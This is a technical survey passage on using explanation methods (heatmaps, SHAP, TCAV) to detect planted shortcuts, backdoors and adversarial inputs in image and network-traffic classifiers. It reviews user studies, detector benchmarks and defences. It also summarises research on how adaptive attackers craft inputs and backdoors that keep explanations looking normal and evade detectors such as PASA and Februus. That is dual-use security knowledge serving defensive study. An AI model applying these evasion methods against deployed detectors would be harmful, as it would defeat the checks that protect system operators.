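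Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a participant who saw the three kinds of image in equal numbers and rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group averaged less than that on the dog breeds. Most people can't tell similar breeds apart, and a map that highlights the dog's head may make a wrong breed more convincing without giving them any way to check it.

Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy for people to use. Several of the detectors described earlier rely on these same methods, so a map can contain a statistical signal that a detector can use even when it is too noisy to help an analyst.

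### A planted background

Besides spotting adversarial examples, an analyst may have to judge a whole model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The participants saw images of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

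One of the models had learned a shortcut that the researchers planted by giving each of ten dog breeds its own background in the training images, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test images had the same backgrounds. Another model had trained on random labels, and a third had random weights in its last layer. In a fourth condition, a sound model classified breeds that were not in its training data. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five conditions.

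| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants were suspicious of the model with planted backgrounds but did not reject it as firmly as the other faulty models. With Integrated Gradients, its mean rating was 3.05, slightly higher than the sound model's 2.81. The SmoothGrad median of 2 for random labels is probably a misprint, because the reported mean of 1.31 is too low for that median. If so, participants rejected that model more firmly than that median suggests.

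The heatmaps were not the problem. In a separate test with a classifier of birds and dogs, all 15 attribution methods responded to planted backgrounds. For each type of map in the user study, most participants also said that it did not highlight what they expected, but some who noticed this anomaly still recommended the model.

The labels probably explain the difference. In the other faulty conditions, the models produced visibly wrong labels, and participants gave these as their main reason for rejecting the model. The model with planted backgrounds labelled its test images correctly, so only the heatmaps could reveal the fault. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about. Every group saw heatmaps, so the study doesn't show how much the heatmaps helped.

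Heatmaps were less informative about label flipping. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in the bird and dog data, then compared each mislabelled image's heatmap with the one from a model trained on the correct label. The two looked very similar for every method. Ranking the training data by self-influence was more promising, since finding a mislabelled image required checking an average of 11% of the data.

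### When nobody knows what to look for

Participants in the 2020 study could see the planted backgrounds in every picture. A follow-up, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), examined cases where the investigator neither knows what the shortcut is nor has images that contain it. In its example, an engineer receives a finished model that diagnoses arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray.

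The researchers built such models by adding a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. The models estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as defective if it then reassigned more than 85% of these images to the chosen class, and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

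They then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, $S$, which measures how alike two images look. Write $x$ for an ordinary image, $x^+$ for the same image with the signal, $E_d$ and $E_n$ for the maps from the defective and normal models, and $G$ for an ideal map that highlights only the signal. The three measures are

$$\text{K-SSD}=S\big(E_d(x^+),G\big),\quad \text{CCM}=S\big(E_d(x),E_n(x)\big),\quad \text{FAM}=S\big(E_n(x^+),E_d(x^+)\big).$$

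A good map should score high on the known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD), because it shows a signal that is present. It should score low on the cause-for-concern measure (CCM), because it shows the defect even on an ordinary image. It should also score low on the false alarm measure (FAM), because the normal model's map should not resemble the defective model's. The researchers treat similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

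| Method | Tag, K-SSD | Tag, CCM | Tag, FAM | Blur, K-SSD | Blur, CCM | Blur, FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, and results for the stripes were similar. They mostly failed to show the blur, even when it was present. Another table gives much higher scores for the blur, but those scores conflict with the paper's conclusions. The maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the normal model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it.

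Adebayo and colleagues (2022) conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The CCM scores support this for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive values. Its maps may be similar because they depend too little on the model, since the 2020 study found that they barely changed when the network's upper layers had random weights. The other three methods' scores of 0.35 to 0.39 indicate only weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the defective model's maps did look different. An engineer might still miss the difference, because she would have no normal copy of the model to compare it with. Two normal models might also produce maps this different, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

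The researchers also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, TCAV results or no explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median rating on the same five-point scale.

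| Explanation | Normal, uninformed | Normal, informed | Defective, uninformed | Defective, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every explanation lowered the uninformed group's rating of defective models from 4 to 3, but the group still didn't reject them. Influential training images lowered the rating of normal models just as much, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Only informed participants given TCAV rejected the defective models. But someone has to think of a concept before TCAV can test it, and the scores for ordinary concepts didn't reveal the planted signal. Dividing images into segments to find concepts automatically isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

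### Replacing the analyst with a classifier

The maps might contain evidence that people overlook. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by training a classifier to judge from one explanation whether the explained model relied on a spurious signal. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the explainer divergence score is its accuracy on the remaining 60, where 0.5 is chance.

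The theory behind the score links it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. With equal numbers of each kind and the loss measured in bits, the best possible classifier has a loss of

$$1-D_{\text{JS}}(\text{defective},\text{normal}).$$

The researchers use accuracy instead because their classifiers were too imperfect for the loss to give a reliable estimate.

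The test images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated shapes. The signal was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients on images without the signal, which are the ones an investigator who doesn't know the defect would have to examine.

| Signal | dSprites, affected class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, affected class | 3dshapes, other classes |
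|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier identified defective models almost perfectly, even from images of unrelated classes, where the researchers could see no obvious sign of a defect in the maps.

This is compatible with people's poor results, because the CCM measures visible similarity, while the divergence score measures whether a trained classifier can find any consistent difference. If every map from a defective model were 1% brighter in one corner, the maps would look almost identical to those of a normal model and the CCM would be close to 1, yet a classifier could learn to separate the two sets perfectly.

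The divergence score also allows a fair comparison between heatmaps, influential examples and concepts, which need different similarity measures under the earlier method. In a test with artificial heatmaps, the divergence score was 0.82 for ideal maps and 0.51 for random noise. The CCM was 0.99 and 1.00, so it barely distinguished them. This may be partly because of how Cardozo and colleagues scaled the maps. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found almost no structural similarity between random images, but the structural similarity index contains constants that push it toward 1 when pixel values are small relative to the assumed range.

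However, the signal was unknown only to a human viewer, because the judging classifier had learned from 70 models with the same defect. A defender facing an unknown shortcut would not have such models. Training the classifier on squares and stripes and testing it on noise would have been a better test of unknown defects. NeuronInspect compares maps across classes and images and does not need a collection of defective models.

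### From spurious correlations to backdoors

Planted correlations and backdoors are both shortcuts that a model learns from its training data. The test that Adebayo and colleagues (2022) used to confirm a defect is also the usual measure of a backdoor's success. The studies are therefore relevant to backdoors, but an analyst is less likely to find a trigger by chance, because it is normally absent from the analyst's clean test data. The source tag in the horse pictures was common enough that anyone who inspected enough heatmaps would see it.

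The CCM is thus the closest match to inspecting a bought model, but it may make the task look easier than it is. In the 2022 study, the signal marked a whole class, so the model could learn to recognise that class without relying much on the bones in the X-ray. A backdoor usually comes from a small share of poisoned images, and the model must still recognise ordinary members of the target class by their real features, so a backdoored model's maps of clean images would probably look more normal.

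The K-SSD results are more relevant once a trigger appears in a live input, and tests with known triggers have also found that some methods locate them. The label is usually wrong in these cases, which may give the analyst a clue that the planted backgrounds did not provide. A person who sees a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign can tell without a heatmap that something has failed, though the heatmap may help to find the cause. The explanation matters more when the analyst can't judge the label, but the dog-breed results suggest that it is also most likely to mislead in those cases.

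### User studies from 2025 and 2026

A search for user studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested whether people can use explanations to detect live attacks. The closest studies each cover part of the problem.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice perturbations in images when shown no explanation. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones with some consistency. Some participants in the 2021 study of wrong labels may therefore have rejected a label because they saw the noise. That study allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, on the assumption that they would not influence anyone.

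*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image but contained no information about the classifier, and they predicted its decisions less well than people who saw no explanation. An analyst with a misleading map could likewise do worse than one with no map.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience viewed plain gradient maps from ordinary and adversarially trained models. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Neither rating measures whether that trust was justified. To measure that, a study would have to mix attacked and clean inputs, show explanations to only some participants, and ask everyone which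 inputs an attacker had altered.

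## Attackers who anticipate the check

Most of the detection rates given so far were measured on attacks that were not designed around the detector. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 systematisation documents attacks that change predictions while keeping the explanations normal, both for live inputs and for backdoored models.

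Pachl, Langer and colleagues report in *A View on Vulnerabilites* that most published attacks on explanations assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. Keeping these details secret may therefore help against outsiders, but it helps less when a company buys a backdoored model, because the supplier knows the weights and may guess which explanation method the buyer will use.

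Noppel and Wressnegger expect many existing defences that clean or reject malicious inputs to work against attacks on explanations too. They make an exception for defences that use explanations, such as Februus, which attackers can bypass because it relies on Grad-CAM to find the trigger. They think attackers could probably also evade explanation-based cleaning of training data, but leave the question open. Poisoned examples may already escape standard influence estimates, as described earlier.

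### PASA against an informed attacker

PASA measures how noise changes the class scores and the attributions. It is one of the few detectors in this field whose designers tested it against an adaptive attacker. Bhusal and colleagues attacked its two parts separately and then together, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet and a perturbation bound of 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels out of 255.

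| Part of PASA attacked | Labels changed | AUROC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| Attributions | 100% | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Class scores | 100% | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Both | 100% | 0.69 | 28.33 |

An attacker who needs only one image to get past the check can easily spare 28 seconds, though Bhusal and colleagues emphasise the extra computing time. The attack on the class scores took a third of a second and still had most of the slower attack's effect.

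Bhusal and colleagues also describe PASA's performance as competitive. On the images from the combined attack, the four earlier detectors had AUROCs from 0.35 (TWS) to 0.59 (U-LOO). TWS would have scored 0.65 with its ranking reversed, so PASA's lead is small. The attack targeted only PASA, so the comparison doesn't show how the other detectors would do against attacks designed for them. Bhusal and colleagues give no catch rate at a low false positive rate for any of these attacks.

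The attacked images' maps overlapped with the clean ones by only 43% on average when the attack targeted the attributions. Bhusal and colleagues argue that it is hard to keep the wrong label and also reproduce the clean map, particularly with a method that satisfies completeness, as Integrated Gradients does. For a single class, completeness guarantees that

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x')-\mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1 \ge |f(x')-f(x)| .$$

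If an attack lowers the "car" score from 9 to 2, completeness requires the attributions for "car" to change by at least 7 in total. But a detector normally computes attributions for the winning class, which is "car" before the attack and, say, "cat" afterwards. If both winning scores are 9, the two attribution maps can have the same total, so completeness doesn't require them to differ.

### When an explanation should stay the same

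Noppel and Wressnegger define the robustness of an explanation by stating which pairs of inputs a requirement covers and how similar their explanations must be. One common version covers nearby inputs with the same predicted class. If $\phi(x)$ is the attribution map of an input $x$, and $x'$ is an altered copy, it requires

$$\|x'-x\|\le r \ \text{ and }\ F(x')=F(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|\le t .$$

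An explanation is robust around $x$ if this holds for every altered copy of that one input, and robust in general if it holds for every pair of inputs. Other versions require identical maps, or limit the difference between the maps to $K$ times the distance between the inputs. With $K=5$, for example, the maps of two inputs within $r=0.1$ of each other can differ by at most 0.5. Researchers have used the term "attributional robustness" for versions with and without the same-class condition, so a defender can't tell from the name alone which version a method provides.

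The same-class condition is crucial for detection. Without it, the map must stay stable even when an attack changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat", which removes the signal that a detector looks for. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that the defender would then be helping an attacker who wants the explanation to look normal. EGAT, the training method from an earlier section, may have this drawback because it penalises any difference between the maps of a clean image and its attacked copy, whether or not the attack changes the label.

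With the condition, the requirement says nothing about inputs whose label has changed. A detector needs a second requirement for those:

$$F(x')\neq F(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|\ge s .$$

The two requirements mean that the map must jump at the decision boundary. Suppose $t=0.2$ and $s=0.8$, and an attack moves an image toward another class in tiny steps. Just before the label changes, the map is within 0.2 of the original map. Just after, it is at least 0.8 away, so that one step must change the map by at least 0.6.

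Noppel and Wressnegger warn that the second requirement helps another kind of attacker, one who wants to change both the prediction and the explanation. A detector might notice the altered map, but the map could mislead an analyst who trusted it.

Even an explanation that meets both requirements may not reveal an attack, because a deployed detector doesn't have the original image's map to compare with. When an attack makes a classifier label a dog as a cat, the image's map could change a great deal and still look like the map of an ordinary cat image.

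### Detection and classification are nearly equally hard

A theorem limits what any detector of small perturbations can plausibly achieve, whether or not it uses explanations. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. The detector is robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance $\epsilon$. He shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on at least as large a share of images.

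The classifier first runs the detector on the input and, if the detector accepts it, uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search must succeed because the clean original is within this distance and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input is within $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ of the original, so its label must be correct.

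For example, suppose an input is the number 0, its class is A, and the detector is robust at distance 2. Every number from −2 to 2 gets either the label A or a rejection. If an attacker moves the input to 1 and the detector rejects it, the classifier searches from 0 to 2 for a number the detector accepts. It will find at least the original 0, and any other accepted number in that range also has the label A.

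Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. This detector may have lower clean accuracy because it also rejects clean images too near a boundary.

Searching every nearby input is impractical for a deep network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. The constructed classifier needs no extra training data, and he cites evidence that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough or the results are too optimistic.

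The results implied such a classifier for 12 of the 14 detectors he examined. The table includes four detectors from earlier comparisons and Jha and colleagues' attribution masking method. The third column is a lower bound on the share of images on which each detector would be robust if its tests had covered the worst case.

| Detector | Data and perturbation bound | Robust with rejection, at least | Best classifier at half the bound |
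|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, $L_2$ of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, 20 levels | 81% | 59% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Attribution masking | ImageNet, 2 levels | 30% | 55% |

Attribution masking passes the check because its errors, including its many false alarms, make the implied classifier worse than existing ones.

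PASA's standard results would fail the same check. With a bound of 32 brightness levels and a nominal false positive rate of 5%, it caught 95.2% of projected gradient descent attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. If the network also misclassifies 10% of clean images, the false alarms, missed attacks and misclassifications add up to a failure rate of at most 19.8%. That would imply a classifier with 80% accuracy under any attack of up to 16 levels, but the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% accuracy at 13 levels. The drop in PASA's AUROC under adaptive attack confirms that its standard test didn't cover the worst case.

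A defender's own adaptive test can also be too weak. One detector in the comparison missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST, with a false positive rate of up to 20%. But the test allowed perturbations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore turn many images into genuine examples of another digit, which a detector should not flag. PASA's AUROC of 0.69 may likewise overestimate its performance against a stronger attack.

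The theorem does not rule out useful detectors. A detector may stop attackers who don't know about it, and even in the worst case it can be robust to perturbations twice as large as a comparable classifier can handle. Results with mathematical guarantees on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this factor of two. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for perturbations of up to 4 levels, and one detector had 37% for up to 8 levels.

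Tramèr can't apply the check to a detector if only its AUROC is reported, because the bound requires a false positive rate and a miss rate at the same threshold. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, because its proof adds two distances together, which doesn't work when size is measured by the number of neighbouring pixels changed. It therefore doesn't apply to SentiNet or Jujutsu. Nor does it cover methods that look for poisoned examples in the training data.

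### Combining explanations and training them to be stable

Noppel and Wressnegger report that combining several explanation methods makes the result harder to manipulate, because an attack on one method usually doesn't carry over to others. For example, if four methods normally give a trigger a score of 0.8 and an attack reduces one of these scores to 0, the average is still 0.6, so the trigger remains visible. Some attacks do carry over between closely related methods, or when the attacker designs them to. The evidence for this protection is empirical, and nothing guarantees that it will hold.

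Disagreement between the methods would be a weak warning sign, because they often disagree about ordinary predictions too.

Explanation-aware adversarial training exposes the model to inputs that would change its explanation and trains it to keep the explanation stable. Doing this directly takes a lot of computation because it requires repeated differentiation. ATEX, one such training method, uses an approximation to reduce the computation. This kind of training makes explanations more stable but does not guarantee stability for any particular input, and it helps detection only if the explanation can still change when the label does.

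Softplus smoothing is a related approach that replaces the network's usual activation function with one that has no sharp corners, so that gradients change less abruptly. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) tested it against three kinds of backdoor: one that changes only the explanation, one that changes both the explanation and the prediction, and one that changes the prediction but leaves the explanation normal. With Grad-CAM and a related method, Relevance-CAM, the median rank correlation between the resulting maps and those of an unattacked model was below 0.3. Kadir and colleagues conclude that all three attacks still succeeded. But a low correlation is odd evidence that the third kind succeeded, because that attacker wants the map to look normal.

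### Certifying individual pixels

A certified explanation comes with a mathematical guarantee. By 2024, researchers could certify that a plain gradient would stay constant within a certain distance of an input, or that a minimum share of the most important pixels would stay the same. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately and works with any attribution method.

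The method adds random noise to the image 100 times, computes a map for each noisy copy and marks the top $K$% of pixels in each map as important. It certifies a pixel as important if the pixel is marked important in significantly more than 75% of the copies, and as unimportant if it is unmarked in significantly more than 75%. Otherwise it abstains. With $K=20$, it would certify a pixel as important if it was in the top 20% in 99 copies, but it would abstain at 80 copies, because a pixel with a true rate of 75% could easily reach 80 by chance.

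The guarantee holds for every perturbation with a straight-line length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the 75% threshold and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.15$, the radius is $0.15\times0.674$, or about 0.10. The method estimates the percentages from a sample, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, not certainty.

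This radius is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness level out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 1.52, about 15 times the certified radius. A larger radius is possible, but for most attribution methods it reduces the share of pixels that can be certified.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the effects, gave the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. For maps computed at the input layer of an 18-layer ResNet, the other backpropagation methods, including the Integrated Gradients method that PASA uses, had almost no certifiable pixels. At the final layer, the plain gradient had many certified pixels, but its map was an almost constant grid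 that located the right object no better than chance.

The certificate covers the map but not whether the label is correct. If a perturbation within the radius changes the label, the certified pixels stay the same, so they can't reveal the attack. The certificate does rule out forging that part of the map with a tiny perturbation, but most patches and stickers are far outside the radius. The method also doesn't check the model itself, so it may certify a misleading map produced by a backdoored model.

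### Disabling a backdoor that controls its explanation

If an explanation can't reveal a backdoor, a defender may still be able to disable it. After studying 36 attacked models, Kadir and colleagues concluded that such backdoors rely partly on batch normalisation. This common step rescales the activations in each channel of a network, using averages saved from training and two learned parameters, a scale and a shift. At test time, their defence replaces it with a version that has no learned parameters:

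$$\hat a_c=\frac{a_c-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}} .$$

Here $a_c$ is an activation in channel $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch of inputs, and $\epsilon$ is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The defence doesn't require retraining.

The table gives results for the backdoor that changes the prediction but leaves the explanation normal. Each row covers a separate model, with a backdoor designed for one explanation method. Before the defence, the backdoor worked every time.

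| Dataset | Explanation method | Attack success after defence | Accuracy on triggered images after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain gradient | 3% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | 0% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relevance-CAM | 1% | 89% |
| German signs | Plain gradient | 57% | 25% |
| German signs | Grad-CAM | 0% | 95% |
| German signs | Relevance-CAM | 0% | 95% |

The defence works very well for the two CAM methods but much worse for the plain gradient. In the plain-gradient test on CIFAR-10, the defended model rarely gave the attacker's chosen label but still misclassified 59% of the triggered images. In another plain-gradient test, where the backdoor changed only the explanation, the defence reduced accuracy on triggered traffic signs from 80% to 10%. Kadir and colleagues blame the instability of plain-gradient explanations, but that doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, because the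 classifier doesn't use the explanation to choose a label.

This evidence is purely experimental. The defence works best when the model processes more than five inputs at once. It doesn't cover models without batch normalisation, although the same backdoors compromised those models too. Kadir and colleagues argue that an attacker who tried to avoid the defence would reduce the model's accuracy on clean data, so ordinary testing would expose the attack.

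## False alarms, delay and drift in operation

Laboratory tests usually contain about as many attacked inputs as clean ones. Attacks on a deployed classifier may be far rarer, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem.

### One hundred attacks in a million inputs

Suppose a classifier receives one million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. The detector raises 95 true alarms, but it also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean inputs, which adds 49,995 false alarms. Only about 0.19% of its alarms are real. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $t$ the catch rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

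$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one alarm in twelve is a real attack. The table overstates the detector's performance, because a threshold strict enough to reduce false alarms would normally also miss more attacks.

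AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. If half of all inputs were attacks, 95% of the alarms in the first row would be real, but the AUROC would be the same. AUROC also averages the catch rate over all false positive rates, most of which are too high to use. False positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to its value.

Tests of PASA, the detector that adds noise to an input, show how misleading this can be. The table gives Bhusal and colleagues' results for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-100.

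| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 0.58 | 26.7% | 29.3% |
| MagNet | 0.91 | 9.5% | 82.6% |
| PASA | 0.92 | 34.5% | 85.3% |

MagNet's AUROC nearly equals PASA's, but at a 1% false positive rate MagNet catches less than a third as many attacks as PASA. Feature Squeezing has an AUROC only slightly above chance, yet at the same rate it catches almost three times as many attacks as MagNet. In the million-input example, PASA's 1% setting would produce about 35 true alarms and 10,000 false ones.

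Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean images, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million. Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on samples of 1,000 clean images, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. A live system also receives clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and these may set off the detector more often. Bhusal and colleagues also warn that a threshold is highly unlikely to give the same false positive rate on test data as on the validation data used to set it.

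### Checking every input or taking a second look

Leave-one-out needs 3,073 runs of the model for a small colour image. Integrated Gradients needs one gradient calculation per step, regardless of the number of features, so PASA's two maps need 100 calculations at 50 steps each.

Bhusal and colleagues timed five detectors on an NVIDIA Titan Xp graphics card. The last column multiplies their averages by a million.

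| Detector | Main work for each image | Time per image | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | Rebuilding the image | 0.7 ms | 12 minutes |
| TWS | Classifying a noisy copy | 5.1 ms | 1.4 hours |
| Feature Squeezing | Classifying filtered copies | 8.5 ms | 2.4 hours |
| PASA | Two Integrated Gradients maps | 15.6 ms | 4.3 hours |
| U-LOO | One Integrated Gradients map | 54.0 ms | 15 hours |

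U-LOO takes more than three times as long as PASA, which is puzzling because U-LOO needs only one map and PASA needs two. The two implementations may have used different settings.

A service that handles a million images a day could run any of these detectors on every image. In a car, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves only 33 milliseconds for each. On this hardware, PASA would take nearly half of that to check a single road sign, so checking three signs one after another would take too long.

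Februus (Doan et al.) is also fast enough to run on every input, but SentiNet (Chou et al.) is not. Even at one second per image, SentiNet would take more than 11 days to process a million images, so it is better suited to rechecking inputs that a faster detector has flagged. The same is true of leave-one-out.

A second, slower check can also remove false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the true alarms in the first example and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 500 false alarms would remain, and 15% of alarms would be real. At one second each, checking the 50,090 flagged inputs would take 14 hours. The 15% figure assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. If blurred images set off both, many more false alarms would remain. The second check also can't catch the five attacks that the first one missed.

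### When ordinary change looks like an attack

The data a classifier receives can change without any attacker, so a detector in operation has to deal with both natural shifts and deliberate attacks. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) separates the two and treats only attacks as a matter of adversarial robustness.

In the spam filter from the first section, an ordinary note from a known sender scores −2. The constant contributes −1 and the known sender contributes the other −1, which is all of the note's attribution. If the sender adds a link to their email signature, the link contributes 1.5 and raises the score to −0.5. The filter still classifies the note as legitimate, but the link now accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 in absolute attribution, or 60%. A detector that had learned the old pattern might flag every message this person sends.

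A modest shift in the suspicion scores of clean inputs can multiply false alarms. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%. If the scores then rise by one standard deviation, the detector flags 9.2% of clean inputs. If they fall by one standard deviation instead, it flags only 0.04%, but it may also miss more attacks.

When attacks are rare, an operator can watch for drift without knowing which alarms are real. In the example, attacks make up 0.01% of inputs, so the alarm rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. A gradual rise across many users suggests drift, while a cluster of alarms from one source should be investigated. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a dirty camera lens can also cause a cluster from one source, and an attacker can spread an attack over many accounts.

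Setting a new threshold on recent inputs restores the intended alarm rate, and calibrating PASA takes only about 15 seconds. But the recent inputs may contain attacks. If 5% of them were attacks and had the highest scores, a threshold set to flag 1% of inputs would miss four fifths of the attacks. A person should therefore check a sample before the operator recalibrates.

### Explanation drift in network traffic

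An intrusion detection system classifies network traffic as normal or as some kind of attack. Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, tested whether changes in SHAP explanations could reveal traffic altered to fool such a system. Their peer-reviewed study appeared in the *International Journal of Information Security*. By "explanation drift" they mean the difference between the explanations of an input $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, not a gradual change in the data:

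$$D(x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')| .$$

The detector also counts how many of the most important features stay the same. For example, if an attack changes the attributions of four features from (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), the drift is 0.2, and one of the top two features remains. The detector raises an alarm if the drift is high or the overlap is low.

The researchers trained two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, to classify sequences of five traffic records as normal traffic or one of nine kinds of attack. Both were about 96% accurate on clean data. The fast gradient sign method cut accuracy to 60.9% for the LSTM and 51.3% for the GRU, and projected gradient descent with the same bound cut it to about a third for both.

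On 100 pairs of inputs, the simple rule had an AUROC of 0.82 for the LSTM and 0.75 for the GRU. A logistic regression trained on six measures of change raised these to 0.88 and 0.87. The researchers used so few pairs because this form of SHAP is slow. They then tested the simple rule on 2,000 samples using a faster form of SHAP.

| Network | AUROC | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.70 | 72.1% | 15.5% |
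| GRU | 0.73 | 71.4% | 13.9% |

The last column gives a false positive rate for failed attacks, not for ordinary traffic. In the test with 100 pairs, Maseno and colleagues counted a pair as an attack only if the perturbation changed the predicted label. They seem to have done the same in the larger test, because its figures imply that 37% of the LSTM cases and 47% of the GRU cases were attacks, which match the shares of perturbations that succeeded. Neither test compared an untouched input with itself, and the drift in such a comparison would be zero.

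A live system also has no clean copy of an incoming input to compare it with. It could compare the input with earlier traffic from the same computer, but it would then pick up ordinary changes in traffic as well. The study doesn't show how large those changes would be, because it split the sequences at random into training and test data instead of testing on later traffic. Neighbouring sequences shared four of their five records, so the test data may also have closely resembled the training data.

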